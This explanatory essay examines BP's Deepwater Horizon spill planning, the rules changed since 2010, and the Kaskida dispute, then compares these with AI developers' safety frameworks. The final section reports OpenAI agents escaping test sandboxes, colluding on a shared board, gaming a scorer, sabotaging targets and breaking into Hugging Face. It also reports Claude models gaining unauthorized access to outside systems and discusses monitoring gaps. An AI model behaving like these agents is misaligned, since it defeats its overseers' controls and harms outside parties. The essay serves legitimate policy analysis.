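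Some parts of the plans helped in 2010, so the plans did more than reassure. Many people told the U.S. Coast Guard team that the incident command system, a standard structure for organizing responders from different agencies and companies, had worked as intended. BP's plan used this system and included 45 pages of its forms. BP also called its main contractors immediately, and officials had approved the use of dispersants in advance, although the Environmental Protection Agency later intervened over their volume and toxicity.

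The praise for the command system came partly from people who worked within it, so it deserves some caution. The team also acknowledged that political pressure and communications outside the chain of command caused problems. Still, the praise is reasonable evidence against the claim that everything in the plans was useless.

Clarke accepts that some disaster planning works. Guillén notes that Clarke's book includes disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm. In an interview with Grist (2010), Clarke praised planning in the chemical and airline industries and acknowledged successes with fairly small spills in enclosed waters. His theory predicts that the parts of a plan based on regular practice will work and the parts stretched to cover something unprecedented will fail.

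From 1990 to 2010, the US response system dealt with about 1,500 spills a year, so responders had plenty of practice at calling contractors and setting up a command post. But they had never skimmed up most of a huge spill in open water, and no one had closed a deepwater blowout from the top.

Responders partly or wholly improvised some of the most effective measures, such as the large burning campaign and the capping stack. This fits the argument in Eriksson and McConnell's *Contingency planning for crisis management* that neither good nor poor planning guarantees a response of the same quality. Too many influences on a crisis are unpredictable, so they advise against rushing to vilify planners. Their argument is a fair defence of whoever wrote BP's shoreline passage, but it is less persuasive for the skimming figures, because planners could have worked out beforehand how little oil a skimmer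 would encounter.

Clarke's explanation raises the harder question of whom BP's plan reassured, since the public had no chance to comment on the plan and many Coast Guard staff never saw it. But an approved plan can reassure people who haven't read it. BP cited its response capabilities as a reason to expect no significant harm to the coast, and the government's area committees relied on company plans to supply enough equipment.

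Guillén's main criticism of the book is that Clarke wavers between saying that fantasy documents leave an organization's behavior unchanged and saying that they increase the danger by making people less vigilant. Guillén suspects the second view is correct. The area committees, which left large blowouts out of their own plans, are a good example of it.

Clarke's account and the Coast Guard team's are compatible. The formula produced a very reassuring recovery rate, and neither BP nor the MMS had much reason to question it. Some insiders evidently knew the plans were unrealistic. Clarke told Grist that after a talk on fantasy documents to regulators and oil companies, a man quietly agreed but added that "we kind of have to pretend" otherwise. One anonymous remark cannot establish how common that attitude was, but any single company would have found the pretence hard to drop. *A plan for (certain)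 failure* (Brown and Eriksson, 2008) had observed before the spill that plans reassure the organizations that write them as well as policymakers and the public.

### The liability cap

Companies also have a financial reason to prepare for disasters if they expect to pay for them. The Oil Pollution Act weakened that incentive by limiting an offshore operator's liability for economic and environmental damages to $75 million per spill, although the operator still had to pay the full cost of removing the oil. The cap did not apply if the company had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules. BP said in 2010 that it would pay legitimate claims above the cap.

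Suppose, using invented numbers, that a $20 million safety measure would cut the chance of a spill from 2 percent to 1 percent, and that the spill would cause $10 billion in damages. The measure would prevent an expected $100 million in damages, far more than it costs. But a company that pays at most $75 million in damages would save an expected $750,000, so on that basis it would not buy the measure.

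The economist Michael Greenstone told Congress in 2010 that the liability cap encouraged companies to take too little care and to drill where a spill would do the most harm, and he recommended removing it. Smaller oil companies objected that they could not insure against unlimited liability and that only the largest companies would remain in the Gulf. Removing the cap would also have a limited effect, because a company cannot pay more than it has. A small operator facing a $10 billion claim would go bankrupt, so the part of the claim it could not pay would not affect its decisions.

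W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a solution to this problem in the *Vanderbilt Law Review* in 2011. A company would be strictly liable, meaning liable even without negligence, up to the limit of its resources and insurance. It would also pay an annual tax equal to the expected damage beyond that limit. Similarly, Clarke suggested to *Grist* that the industry might pay more up front in return for being allowed to take the risk.

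The liability cap is a plausible reason for taking too little care in general, but it does not explain the particular weaknesses of BP's plan very well. BP's liability for removal costs had no limit, so every barrel skimmed at sea could reduce what it would have to pay. BP was also rich enough to be worth suing, and its total costs eventually came to about 800 times the cap. Its incentive to prepare was weaker than it should have been, but still strong.

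### The industry's defence

The industry rejected the commission's broadest conclusion. In AAPG Explorer's *Disaster unmitigated*, API's Erik Milito defended the industry's commitment to safety. The trade association NOIA denied that the problem was systemic and said the Gulf's safety record was "not because the industry has been lucky".

Disasters on Macondo's scale are so rare that skill, luck or both could explain the Gulf's clean record before 2010.

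The industry's emphasis on prevention is a stronger argument. Oil that stays in the well needs no cleanup, and some of the industry's critics also emphasized prevention. *Exxon Valdez Oil Spill*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, called for better response preparations but gave priority to preventing spills. Freudenburg and Gramling also wanted the emphasis to be on "true prevention".

But an industry that makes that argument has to take prevention seriously, and in its lobbying the oil industry did not always do so. The commission reports that API opposed both the mandatory safety management systems and changes to incident-reporting rules that would have helped identify safety risks. Good prevention can also weaken preparedness. The U.S. Coast Guard team found that success in preventing spills had led people to think they could manage with fewer resources.

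The industry claimed that no fleet could collect such a flow in the open sea, which is probably true of skimmers. Clarke similarly told Grist that no response to a large spill on the open seas is effective. The commission was more hopeful, telling Congress that industry and government "can and must be prepared" for deepwater risks. The results in 2010 support Clarke's view about collecting oil from the water and the commission's view about capturing it at the well.

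If the companies believed this about skimmers, though, they should have said so in their plans. They could have forecast that they would recover 5 percent of the oil and let regulators decide whether drilling was still worthwhile. Clarke thought a society might reasonably accept such a risk after an open discussion, as people do when they board an airplane. BP listed more than enough skimming capacity on paper, which made that discussion look unnecessary.

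The remaining defence of the plans is that criticism of them relies on hindsight, and some of the criticism after the spill does. A planner in 2008 could have imagined many disasters that never happened, and nobody would now praise a company for preparing for them. Nobody could reasonably have expected BP to predict buckled drill pipe or a miswired control panel. Clarke quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's remark that "things that have never happened before happen all the time".

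The main weaknesses of BP's plan were visible without hindsight. Before the explosion, BP had estimated in writing a larger flow than Macondo's, and had listed storage that would fill after about 15 hours of skimming at the rate it claimed. The Ixtoc blowout had already shown that a well could flow for nine months.

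## Changes to spill planning rules since 2010

BP's 2009 spill plan met the federal standard and still failed, so requiring longer plans does not necessarily improve spill responses. Since 2010, regulators have required operators to prove some claims they previously only had to assert, especially about closing a well. However, the old formula for skimming capacity is still in force.

### What the National Commission recommended

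In January 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling urged the Interior Department to overhaul its review of response plans. It recommended that the Coast Guard, the Environmental Protection Agency and NOAA approve each plan alongside Interior, after public comment. It also recommended that officials verify that each operator could carry out its plan, and that they use operators' worst-case estimates in environmental reviews. In earlier reviews, the MMS had given 4,600 barrels as the most likely size of a large spill.

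The commission also wanted each plan to show that the operator's containment equipment was "immediately deployable and effective". Each drilling permit application would have to show that the equipment suited that well. Operators would have to design wells to reduce the risk of damage when crews closed them after a blowout, which BP had not considered at Macondo.

Some in the industry argued that more research on cleanup was pointless because no technology would ever collect more than a fraction of spilled oil. The commission called this speculative, since neither industry nor government had invested much in finding out. Congress had never appropriated even half of the research money that the Oil Pollution Act authorized.

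In 2010, the House had already passed a bill containing many of these ideas. At a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Natural Resources' *Final Report of the President's National Commission* (2011), Edward Markey announced a new bill that added recommendations from the commission. The committee's chairman, Doc Hastings, warned against a "rush to legislate" while the cause of the explosion was still uncertain. Neither bill became law.

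Most of the changes to spill planning came from the Interior Department, often as a "notice to lessees". A notice explains how the department interprets its existing regulations. The department can issue one quickly but can't use it to create a new legal duty.

| Recommendation | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Approval by several agencies | Not in the regulations, which give approval to one bureau |
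| Public comment before approval | Not in the regulations |
| Realistic worst cases | Operators submit calculations and government engineers check them |
| Deployable containment equipment | Required, with some physical testing |
| A better measure of skimming capacity | Not adopted |

### Blowout scenarios and flow calculations

In June 2010, while the Macondo well was still flowing, the Interior Department issued a notice ending the exemption that had let BP leave out a blowout scenario. Operators again had to write a scenario and document how they had calculated the flow. A 2015 notice replaced the 2010 notice and kept its main requirements.

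BOEM defines the worst case as the daily flow from all the producible reservoirs exposed to an open hole. If a well passes through several reservoirs, the operator must identify the stage of drilling at which the exposed reservoirs could together release the most. The operator submits its result with supporting data, and geoscientists and engineers at the bureau check the calculation, the assumptions and the choice of similar reservoirs.

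The bureau has also paid for research on the physics of blowouts, including critical flow, which occurs when a mixture of oil and gas reaches its own speed of sound at the narrowest point or the exit. Lowering the pressure downstream then no longer increases the flow, so a model that ignores this limit can overestimate the flow from a blowout. Other projects tested flow models against experiments in large-diameter pipes, because worst-case calculations assume a wide, empty hole.

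BP's 250,000-barrel figure should fail this test, because BP submitted it without a calculation. But a better estimate would have done little for the response in 2010, since BP's worst cases were already larger than the actual flow. The blowout scenario would probably have helped more, because operators have to work out the total spill to complete it.

The response plan still follows a different rule, which requires 30 days of support. A company can therefore give one office a plan that covers 30 days while telling another that a relief well will take 100 days.

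### Capping stacks and drills

Late in 2010, the MMS's short-lived successor issued a notice that, according to the commission, required operators to show that they have "access to and can deploy surface and subsea containment resources" adequate for a blowout. The commission warned that the agency would have to insist on details when enforcing this requirement, since an operator could otherwise comply with a contract and a paragraph of assurances.

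The industry built well containment equipment. The four companies that had pledged $1 billion set up the Marine Well Containment Company. Another group of operators, now called HWCG, built a system around vessels that had worked on the Macondo response. Both groups keep capping stacks ready on the Gulf coast for their members.

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which took over safety regulation from the MMS, then asked for a demonstration. In July 2012, Shell and the Marine Well Containment Company lowered a capping stack through almost 7,000 feet of water, attached it to a test wellhead and pressurized it. HWCG and Noble Energy ran a similar exercise in 2013. In 2016, BSEE put the containment requirement into its well control regulations and began requiring regular pressure tests of capping stacks.

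These exercises are the clearest case since 2010 of regulators testing capacity, because they would have revealed a stack that leaked or failed to latch. The 2002 exercise for a Gulf blowout, by contrast, mainly produced lessons about managing visitors and vendors.

The drills still left out some of the hardest parts of capping a well. A test wellhead is clean and upright, with no oil flowing from it. At Macondo, robots first had to cut away a bent riser, and officials then spent days deciding whether the well could safely stay closed. The capping stack also has to fit the equipment on the seabed and withstand the pressure of the reservoir below.

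When an operator applies for a permit to drill, BSEE uses BOEM's flow model to help decide whether a capping stack alone could close the well or whether the operator would also have to collect oil from it. This is only a calculation, but it addresses the question that BP's engineers had to answer during the emergency.

If a ready-made capping stack had closed Macondo after 21 days, the well would have released 1.3 million barrels, at about 60,000 barrels a day, instead of 4.9 million. That reduction of 3.6 million barrels is about 24 times what skimmers recovered during the entire spill.

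### The 2012 guidance on response plans

In August 2012, BSEE replaced the MMS's 2006 instructions for writing a regional response plan with its *Guidance to Owners and Operators of Offshore Facilities* (2012). In it, the bureau conceded that the recovery capacity listed in plans had overestimated how much oil crews could remove in 2010. Its reviewers would now look at the whole strategy, including burning, dispersants and containment at the well, rather than only checking whether recovery capacity matched the worst-case discharge.

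BSEE also reversed the order in which operators should plan. They should first work out a strategy for the worst case, then identify the resources it would need, and then list equipment. If an operator relied on methods that the formula didn't cover, such as spraying dispersant from aircraft, it should state the effect it expected and its assumptions about encounter rate.

Much of the guidance responds to particular failures in 2010:

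| Problem in 2010 | BSEE's guidance | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The spill outlasted 30 days | Find enough fireproof boom and dispersant for a longer response | Encouraged |
| Crews could not find thick oil | Use remote sensing to detect oil and measure its thickness | Encouraged |
| Skimmers could lose hours unloading | Shorten trips by putting disposal and cleaning sites offshore | Encouraged |
| Source control was an afterthought | Give the person in charge authority to deploy containment equipment | Required, under BSEE's reading of the existing rule |
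| BP's plan had a dead web address | Check that links are up to date | Recommended |
| The public could not read plans | Submit a redacted copy after approval | Encouraged |

BSEE wrote in the notice's introduction that following the encouraged practices would make review easier but "is not required to obtain approval". An operator could therefore ignore the advice about a longer blowout and still comply. BSEE had little choice, because the regulation requires only 30 days and a notice can't change that.

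Most of this guidance adds material to spill plans, but it also gives reviewers grounds to reject a plan like BP's, because a large total is no longer enough on its own. Its effect depends on the reviewers, and in 2010 the Interior Department's safety board doubted that the MMS's reviewers were qualified.

### Attempts to replace the recovery formula

The commission had asked the Coast Guard to revise its own version of the formula so that contractors would benefit from using more efficient skimmers. BSEE also took up the problem and hired Genwest Systems, a spill consultancy, which proposed a calculator that begins with the encounter rate. The calculator then accounts for the share of oil the skimmer picks up, the water that comes with it, the size of the tanks and the time needed to empty them. The National Research Council reviewed the work in 2013 and considered it an improvement on pump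 ratings.

The skimmer from the earlier examples shows how this changes the incentives. In oil 1 millimeter thick, it meets about 350 barrels an hour. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it collects all of it mixed with an equal amount of water, has a 700-barrel tank, and needs three hours to go and unload. The tank fills in one hour, so the skimmer can fill it three times in a 12-hour day.

| Equipment | Credit under the existing formula (barrels a day) | Oil recovered in 12 hours (barrels) |
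|---|---|---|
| Original skimmer | 4,800 | 1,050 |
| Pump twice as large | 9,600 | 1,050 |
| Tank twice as large | 4,800 | 2,100 |

The existing formula gives nothing for the bigger tank, which doubles recovery. A contractor working under the new method would buy it.

The new method is still a calculation whose result depends on the slick thickness regulators choose. If they assume 2.5 millimeters every day, they will again credit operators with oil that skimmers can't encounter. To avoid this, they would need to check the assumed width and speed at sea and reduce the thickness as the oil spreads.

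Under a realistic formula, an operator with a worst case of 250,000 barrels a day also could not show nearly enough skimming capacity. By the earlier estimate, the skimmers held by BP's contractors would encounter about 29,000 barrels a day in thin oil. Regulators would have to refuse the plan or openly accept that most of the oil would stay in the water. This may be one reason the old formula has lasted, although BSEE has not given it as one.

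### The 2016 study of equipment

In 2014, BSEE hired the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton to study how worst cases had changed and what the available equipment could do about them. The first volume of the study, *Worst Case Discharge Analysis* (Buchholz, Krieger and colleagues, 2016), modeled nine blowouts with no response except a relief well. The second volume added skimming, burning, dispersants and temporary source control so that BSEE could compare the results.

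The team started with the worst-case figures in operators' own plans. In the Gulf, these ranged from 4 to 476,000 barrels a day, and they averaged about 60,000 in the central Gulf. The team then picked locations in different regions and assumed each well would flow until a relief well could stop it, or for about a month in the Arctic.

| Location | Total release (barrels) | Compared with Macondo's 4.9 million |
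|---|---|---|
| Mississippi Canyon, Gulf | 81.7 million | 16.7 times |
| Keathley Canyon, Gulf | 30.2 million | 6.2 times |
| DeSoto Canyon, Gulf | 25.5 million | 5.2 times |
| High Island, Gulf | 3.9 million | 0.8 times |
| West Delta, Gulf | 3.6 million | 0.7 times |
| West Cameron, Gulf | 2.0 million | 0.4 times |
| Santa Maria, California | 0.9 million | 0.2 times |
| Posey, Chukchi Sea | 0.7 million | 0.1 times |
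| Flaxman Island, Beaufort Sea | 0.5 million | 0.1 times |

The largest total assumes a flow of 449,000 barrels a day for 182 days. This is probably too high as a forecast, because the flow would decline and many blowouts clog with rock and sand. The California well flows at 5,200 barrels a day, but the team allowed 170 days because no rig on the West Coast could drill the relief well. All seven blowout scenarios outside the Arctic last longer than the 30 days in BSEE's regulation.

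For each location, the team ran 100 simulations with different start dates, using past winds and currents. One model followed the oil and gas rising from the seabed, and another followed the oil as it drifted and weathered. The team counted surface oil as recoverable at 8 grams per square meter, which for a typical crude is a layer about 0.009 millimeters thick. The skimmer in the earlier examples would meet roughly 3 barrels an hour in such a layer, so a map of "recoverable" oil at that threshold includes a lot of water that is hardly worth skimming.

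Three outside experts reviewed the modeling in September 2016. According to BSEE's reply, they found the results adequate for the study's purpose but worried about uncertainty building up over long simulations. The modelers had varied the weather but kept almost everything else fixed, including the composition of the oil. Droplet size strongly affects where the oil goes, but nobody had measured it near a full-scale blowout, so the modelers extrapolated from laboratory data.

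One reviewer said that experienced responders would consider many of the conclusions common knowledge. That makes the models more believable but also suggests that planners could have reached similar conclusions without them.

BSEE acknowledged the uncertainties but declined to rerun the models, and said it would use the study in rewriting its response plan regulations. The study compared whole response methods under the same conditions, which no operator's plan had done, but it did not test any company's equipment.

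### The regulations in 2026

BSEE had still not finished the rewrite nine years later. In its *Regulatory Agenda* (2025), published that July, the bureau wrote that it "plans to prepare" an update of Part 254, the regulation on response plans, which it had last revised substantially 28 years earlier. In March 2023, it had invited tribal leaders to consult on the rewrite. The same agenda lists a final rule that would amend Part 254, but only to rename the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America.

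As of July 15, 2026, the online Code of Federal Regulations still requires operators to calculate skimming capacity with the old method and plan to support operations for a 30-day blowout (eCFR, *What information must I include in the “Worst case discharge scenario” appendix?*). An April 2025 copy of the Code also keeps the two-year allowance for operators without an approved plan and the option to list spill team members by position.

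BP's 2009 figures would therefore still pass the old calculation. BP would now also have to document the flow and have access to a capping stack, and its reviewers would know that the skimming total is inflated. These are important improvements, but only the capping stack would have removed much of the danger.

On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged BOEM and BSEE into a new Marine Minerals Administration. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* keeps all existing regulations in force. It also leaves revenue collection in a separate office, so the merger does not fully restore the old MMS's conflict between raising money and policing safety. But offshore leasing and safety enforcement are again under one director.

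Burgum's order justifies the merger partly on the grounds that reviews of Deepwater Horizon mainly blamed companies' operational failures, not the organization of the MMS. This is a fair account of what caused the blowout, but it omits the commission's conclusion that the government needed "fundamental reform" in the structure of its oversight.

Supporters of the merger can point to duplicated management and to staff who already share offices in several cities. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reports that senior lawmakers thought the merger could weaken oversight. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) adds that people who had investigated the regulator after the spill also warned of problems. A merger does not by itself test or weaken any company's response. The merger order tells the new agency's director to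 expand the inspection program and report on it within a year, and that report may be a better guide to the merger's effects.

The department has also proposed loosening some drilling rules. In February 2026, BSEE proposed changes to its 2023 rule on blowout preventers and well control. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* describes the changes as relaxing certain requirements. In August, the Interior Department (2026) proposed revising its 2016 rule for exploratory drilling in the Arctic and took comments until October 5. This was the Trump administration's second attempt to revise the rule, according to Anchondo (2026) in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*. Both proposals mainly concern drilling operations and would not change the skimming formula.

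### The dispute over Kaskida

The most prominent recent argument about a worst-case figure concerns BP's Kaskida project, about 250 miles off Louisiana. Kaskida would be BP's first completely new oilfield in the Gulf since the 2010 spill. BP plans to spend $5 billion on it and produce up to 80,000 barrels a day. It plans to start production in 2029 (Natter, 2026, *bp wins key approval for Kaskida deepwater project in U.S. Gulf*).

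Earthjustice's *Federal Government Rejects Development Plan for BP’s First Completely New Oilfield* reports that BOEM did not accept BP's first development plan and required changes, after members of Congress objected and tens of thousands of people commented. BP had faced no comparable scrutiny over Macondo. The government approved a plan for the project in March 2026.

On April 20, the anniversary of the Deepwater Horizon explosion, five environmental groups asked a federal appeals court in Atlanta to review the approval of BP's ultra-deepwater drilling project. Earthjustice's *Petition for Review* (2026) calls the approval "arbitrary, capricious, and not in accordance with law". In Earthjustice's press release, *Lawsuit Targets Trump Administration Approval of BP’s New Ultra-Deepwater Drilling Project*, the groups claim that BP underestimated the worst-case spill by at least half a million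 barrels and did not show that it had equipment certified for the site's extreme conditions. They also put the risk of losing control of a well there at six to seven times that of a typical deepwater well. One of the groups, the Turtle Island Restoration Network (2026), adds that the Interior Department used BP's worst-case spill estimate in its environmental review.

The groups making these claims are trying to overturn the approval. If they are right about the volume, BOEM either missed an error in its independent check or accepted an assumption that the groups reject. Half a million barrels could come from a small disagreement. It equals 5,000 barrels a day over a 100-day blowout, and is less than 2 percent of the 30 million barrels that Buchholz and colleagues modeled for Keathley Canyon, the part of the Gulf where Kaskida lies.

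The dispute shows the planning process has improved. Outsiders can now argue about a total volume, whereas BP's regional plan gave only an unexplained daily rate. The government is also using an operator's worst-case estimate in an environmental review, as the commission recommended.

The complaint about equipment probably matters more than the one about the spill estimate. Correcting the estimate by half a million barrels would change the figure on file and perhaps the amount of boom and dispersant on order. If the available capping stacks could not hold the pressure of a Kaskida well, BP would again have to wait for a relief well. BSEE can examine whether the stacks could hold that pressure when BP applies for permits to drill, and a pressure test would be better evidence than another spill estimate.

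## Comparison with risk plans written by AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models also publish plans for disasters that have not yet happened. Many of their models now work as agents, which run programs and take long series of actions without a person approving each one. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, got out of a test and broke into another company's computers. The harm was nothing like that of an oil spill, but the event gives some idea of what the plans cover and miss.

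### Frameworks and risk reports

In a safety framework, an AI developer sets danger thresholds and promises safeguards for models that cross them. For example, a developer might test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. If it can, the developer adds filters that block such requests and tightens security around the model's weights, because anyone who copied these numbers could run the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework.

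In a risk report, an AI developer argues that its present models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers dangerous misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions), the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. On misalignment, Anthropic defends eight claims, several of them hedged. It considers it "very unlikely" that it has failed to notice severe, pervasive misalignment, and thinks that if such misalignment existed, safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also lists ways it could be wrong. BP's plan added up equipment and made no comparable argument.

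A company can also rewrite its framework when it likes. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes complaints by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. One is that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped a commitment to slow down or stop, whatever competitors did, if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed the flexibility.

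### What the laws require

Three laws cover AI developers' risk plans, though New York's does not take effect until January 1, 2027. California's applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models.

| Law | Main duties | Who can check | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | Emergency services office receives reports, attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
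| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, with 72 hours to report incidents | New office in the state's financial regulator, attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

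The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. Developers who follow its safety chapter write a framework, report on each model it covers and, with exceptions, have outsiders evaluate the models. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026.

In California, nobody has to approve a framework before the developer releases a model. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the law does not let officials reject a framework for having weak safeguards. The MMS had that power over spill plans but approved BP's anyway, partly because the plan met the official standard.

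Holding companies to their own promises gives them a reason to promise little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers, found commitments so vague that readers could hardly predict what a company would do or tell whether it had done what it promised. Calvin makes a related complaint, that Anthropic wrote a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Amodei defended this too as necessary flexibility. A company may well follow stricter rules voluntarily than it would accept as legally enforceable, but it can drop the voluntary ones.

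### Who defines the worst case

The government defined the worst-case discharge for a Gulf well, and the operator calculated it. For AI developers, California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers a few ways that harm could happen, including weapons assistance, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control.

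The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a much higher threshold, defining "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Deepwater Horizon, which killed eleven people and cost BP a little over $60 billion, would not have met that threshold on those figures.

Both definitions set a minimum severity for an event to count, whereas BP's 250,000 barrels a day was an estimate of how bad a blowout could get. A minimum helps a company decide which dangers to study, but it is little help in working out how many people, computers or outside experts a response would need, because the worst event above the minimum could be any size.

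Developers also choose the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as dangerous. Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons between its two risk reports. Such changes can be justified as understanding improves, and the August report has a section on them. But an operator in the Gulf could not have changed the MMS's definition to keep its well from exceeding it.

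### Counted safeguards and tested ones

AI developers test their safeguards far more than Gulf operators tested skimming. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' safety claims, reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. The nearest equivalent in 2009 would have been an MMS inspector taking a skimmer out to a real slick and measuring how much oil it recovered.

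A safeguard can still fail because it is not running. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the gap led Anthropic to retroactively raise its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons.

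As with skimmers, the result also depends on how much reaches the device. For a classifier, the relationship is roughly:

*share of dangerous requests stopped = share the classifier screens × share of those it catches*

In a hypothetical case, a classifier that screens 80 percent of dangerous requests and catches 99 percent of those stops 79 percent overall. Raising the catch rate to 99.9 percent would increase the total only to 80 percent, while screening 95 percent of requests at the original catch rate would increase it to 94 percent. A developer that publishes only the catch rate, like an operator that quotes pump ratings, omits how much of the hazard its system reaches.

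The distinction matters less if the models are too weak to do catastrophic damage. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk as of July was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Material missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

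This is like approving a well because the reservoir is small. That is a good reason while it remains true, but it won't stay true for long because AI developers are trying to make their models more capable. The report's conclusion will then have to depend more on its other arguments, which METR's reviewers found weaker.

### Shared wording and shared gaps

The five Gulf plans were almost interchangeable. AI frameworks also share elements, which METR has listed, but the 2025 assessment of twelve developers suggests that they differ much more than the oil plans did. A company that adopted the best practice of any peer on every point would score 54 percent, three times the median of about 18 percent. Combining nearly identical frameworks would hardly raise the score.

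Even the combined framework would miss almost half the available marks, so on many points no company had a full answer. The assessment acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) is harsher. MIRI, a research institute that considers advanced AI likely to be catastrophic, read five companies' documents and argued that they fall short of the basic risk assessment expected in mature industries and hide the hardest problems. Some of those documents are now out of date, and within days OpenAI replaced the version MIRI had criticized. Maturity is also a doubtful standard, because offshore drilling had decades of engineering experience by 2010, yet several of its largest companies had spill plans for the Gulf of Mexico that listed walruses, which do not live there.

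AI developers can also inherit mistakes from a shared supplier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside companies' systems. The same partner built all four. In each, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The Response Group's template similarly spread a dead man's phone number through several oil plans, with less serious results.

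### What outside reviewers can verify

METR has reviewed several developers' claims in 2026, and the terms have varied a great deal:

| METR's work | What it could see | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| August, OpenAI's escaped agents | About 1,300 agent transcripts, with three investigators on site for six days | Whether safeguards worked was out of scope |
| October, Anthropic on misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
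| November, Anthropic on automated research | The private report and extensive other data | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Nobody outside BP published a comparable critique of its spill plan before the explosion.

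Unlike the MMS, however, METR has no power to act on such a finding.

Readers also have to take some of METR's conclusions on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". After the oil spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Safety is not proprietary* took the opposite view in its title. The case for sharing is simpler in oil, because explaining how hydrates blocked one company's containment dome makes every company's next dome safer, while explaining how one company sped up AI research might help others speed up too. Some of Anthropic's secrecy may therefore be in the public interest and some may just protect its lead, but an outsider can't tell how much of it does either.

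In September, Amodei proposed that every leading developer give evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because bank supervisors work for the government and a bank cannot remove them, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access. SE Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees, that some have close social ties to AI companies, and that it accepts free use of the companies' models even though it refuses their money.

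METR's published criticism is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. The points about authority and staffing are harder to answer. Even the MMS, which had the authority, had too few qualified people to check spill plans.

### What OpenAI's plan covered

The OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden "flag" as proof. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found in the transcripts.

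On July 8, an agent set up a message board in a shared storage system after deciding it could not solve its task legitimately. More than 50 other agents posted there within hours. They quickly worked out how the test generated its flags, then spent days trying to fool an automatic scorer that they thought might disqualify them for obvious cheating. They sabotaged the programs they were supposed to break into, and some ended their own runs early to gather information for the rest.

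About 1,200 agents used the board, although each was supposed to be isolated in its own computing environment, or sandbox. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigators found that the most common reason for the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's earlier account, reported by The Decoder, was that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions.

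The April 2025 version of OpenAI's published framework covered parts of this. It treated cybersecurity as one of three dangers with formal thresholds, and it listed monitoring and systems that block harmful actions as possible protections against a misaligned model. But it placed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards among "research categories", which OpenAI planned to study but had not yet given thresholds. It had no scenario in which hundreds of agents cooperated across separate sandboxes.

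The framework was also poorly suited to the timing of the attack. It required safeguards before deployment for a model at the "High" level, and during development only for a model at the "Critical" level. The attack happened during a test and mainly involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Developers know least about a model's behavior at that stage. Operators likewise knew least about exploratory wells, and the MMS had let them skip the blowout scenario for many of those wells.

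OpenAI's agreement with the investigators limited them to the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration, so they did not assess the safeguards or OpenAI's plans for fixing them. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reprints a statement that OpenAI had redacted almost nothing else of importance. The public therefore has a detailed account of the agents' actions but no independent assessment of those plans. After Deepwater Horizon, by contrast, the Coast Guard's reviewers and the National Commission examined the discharge plan as well as the spill.

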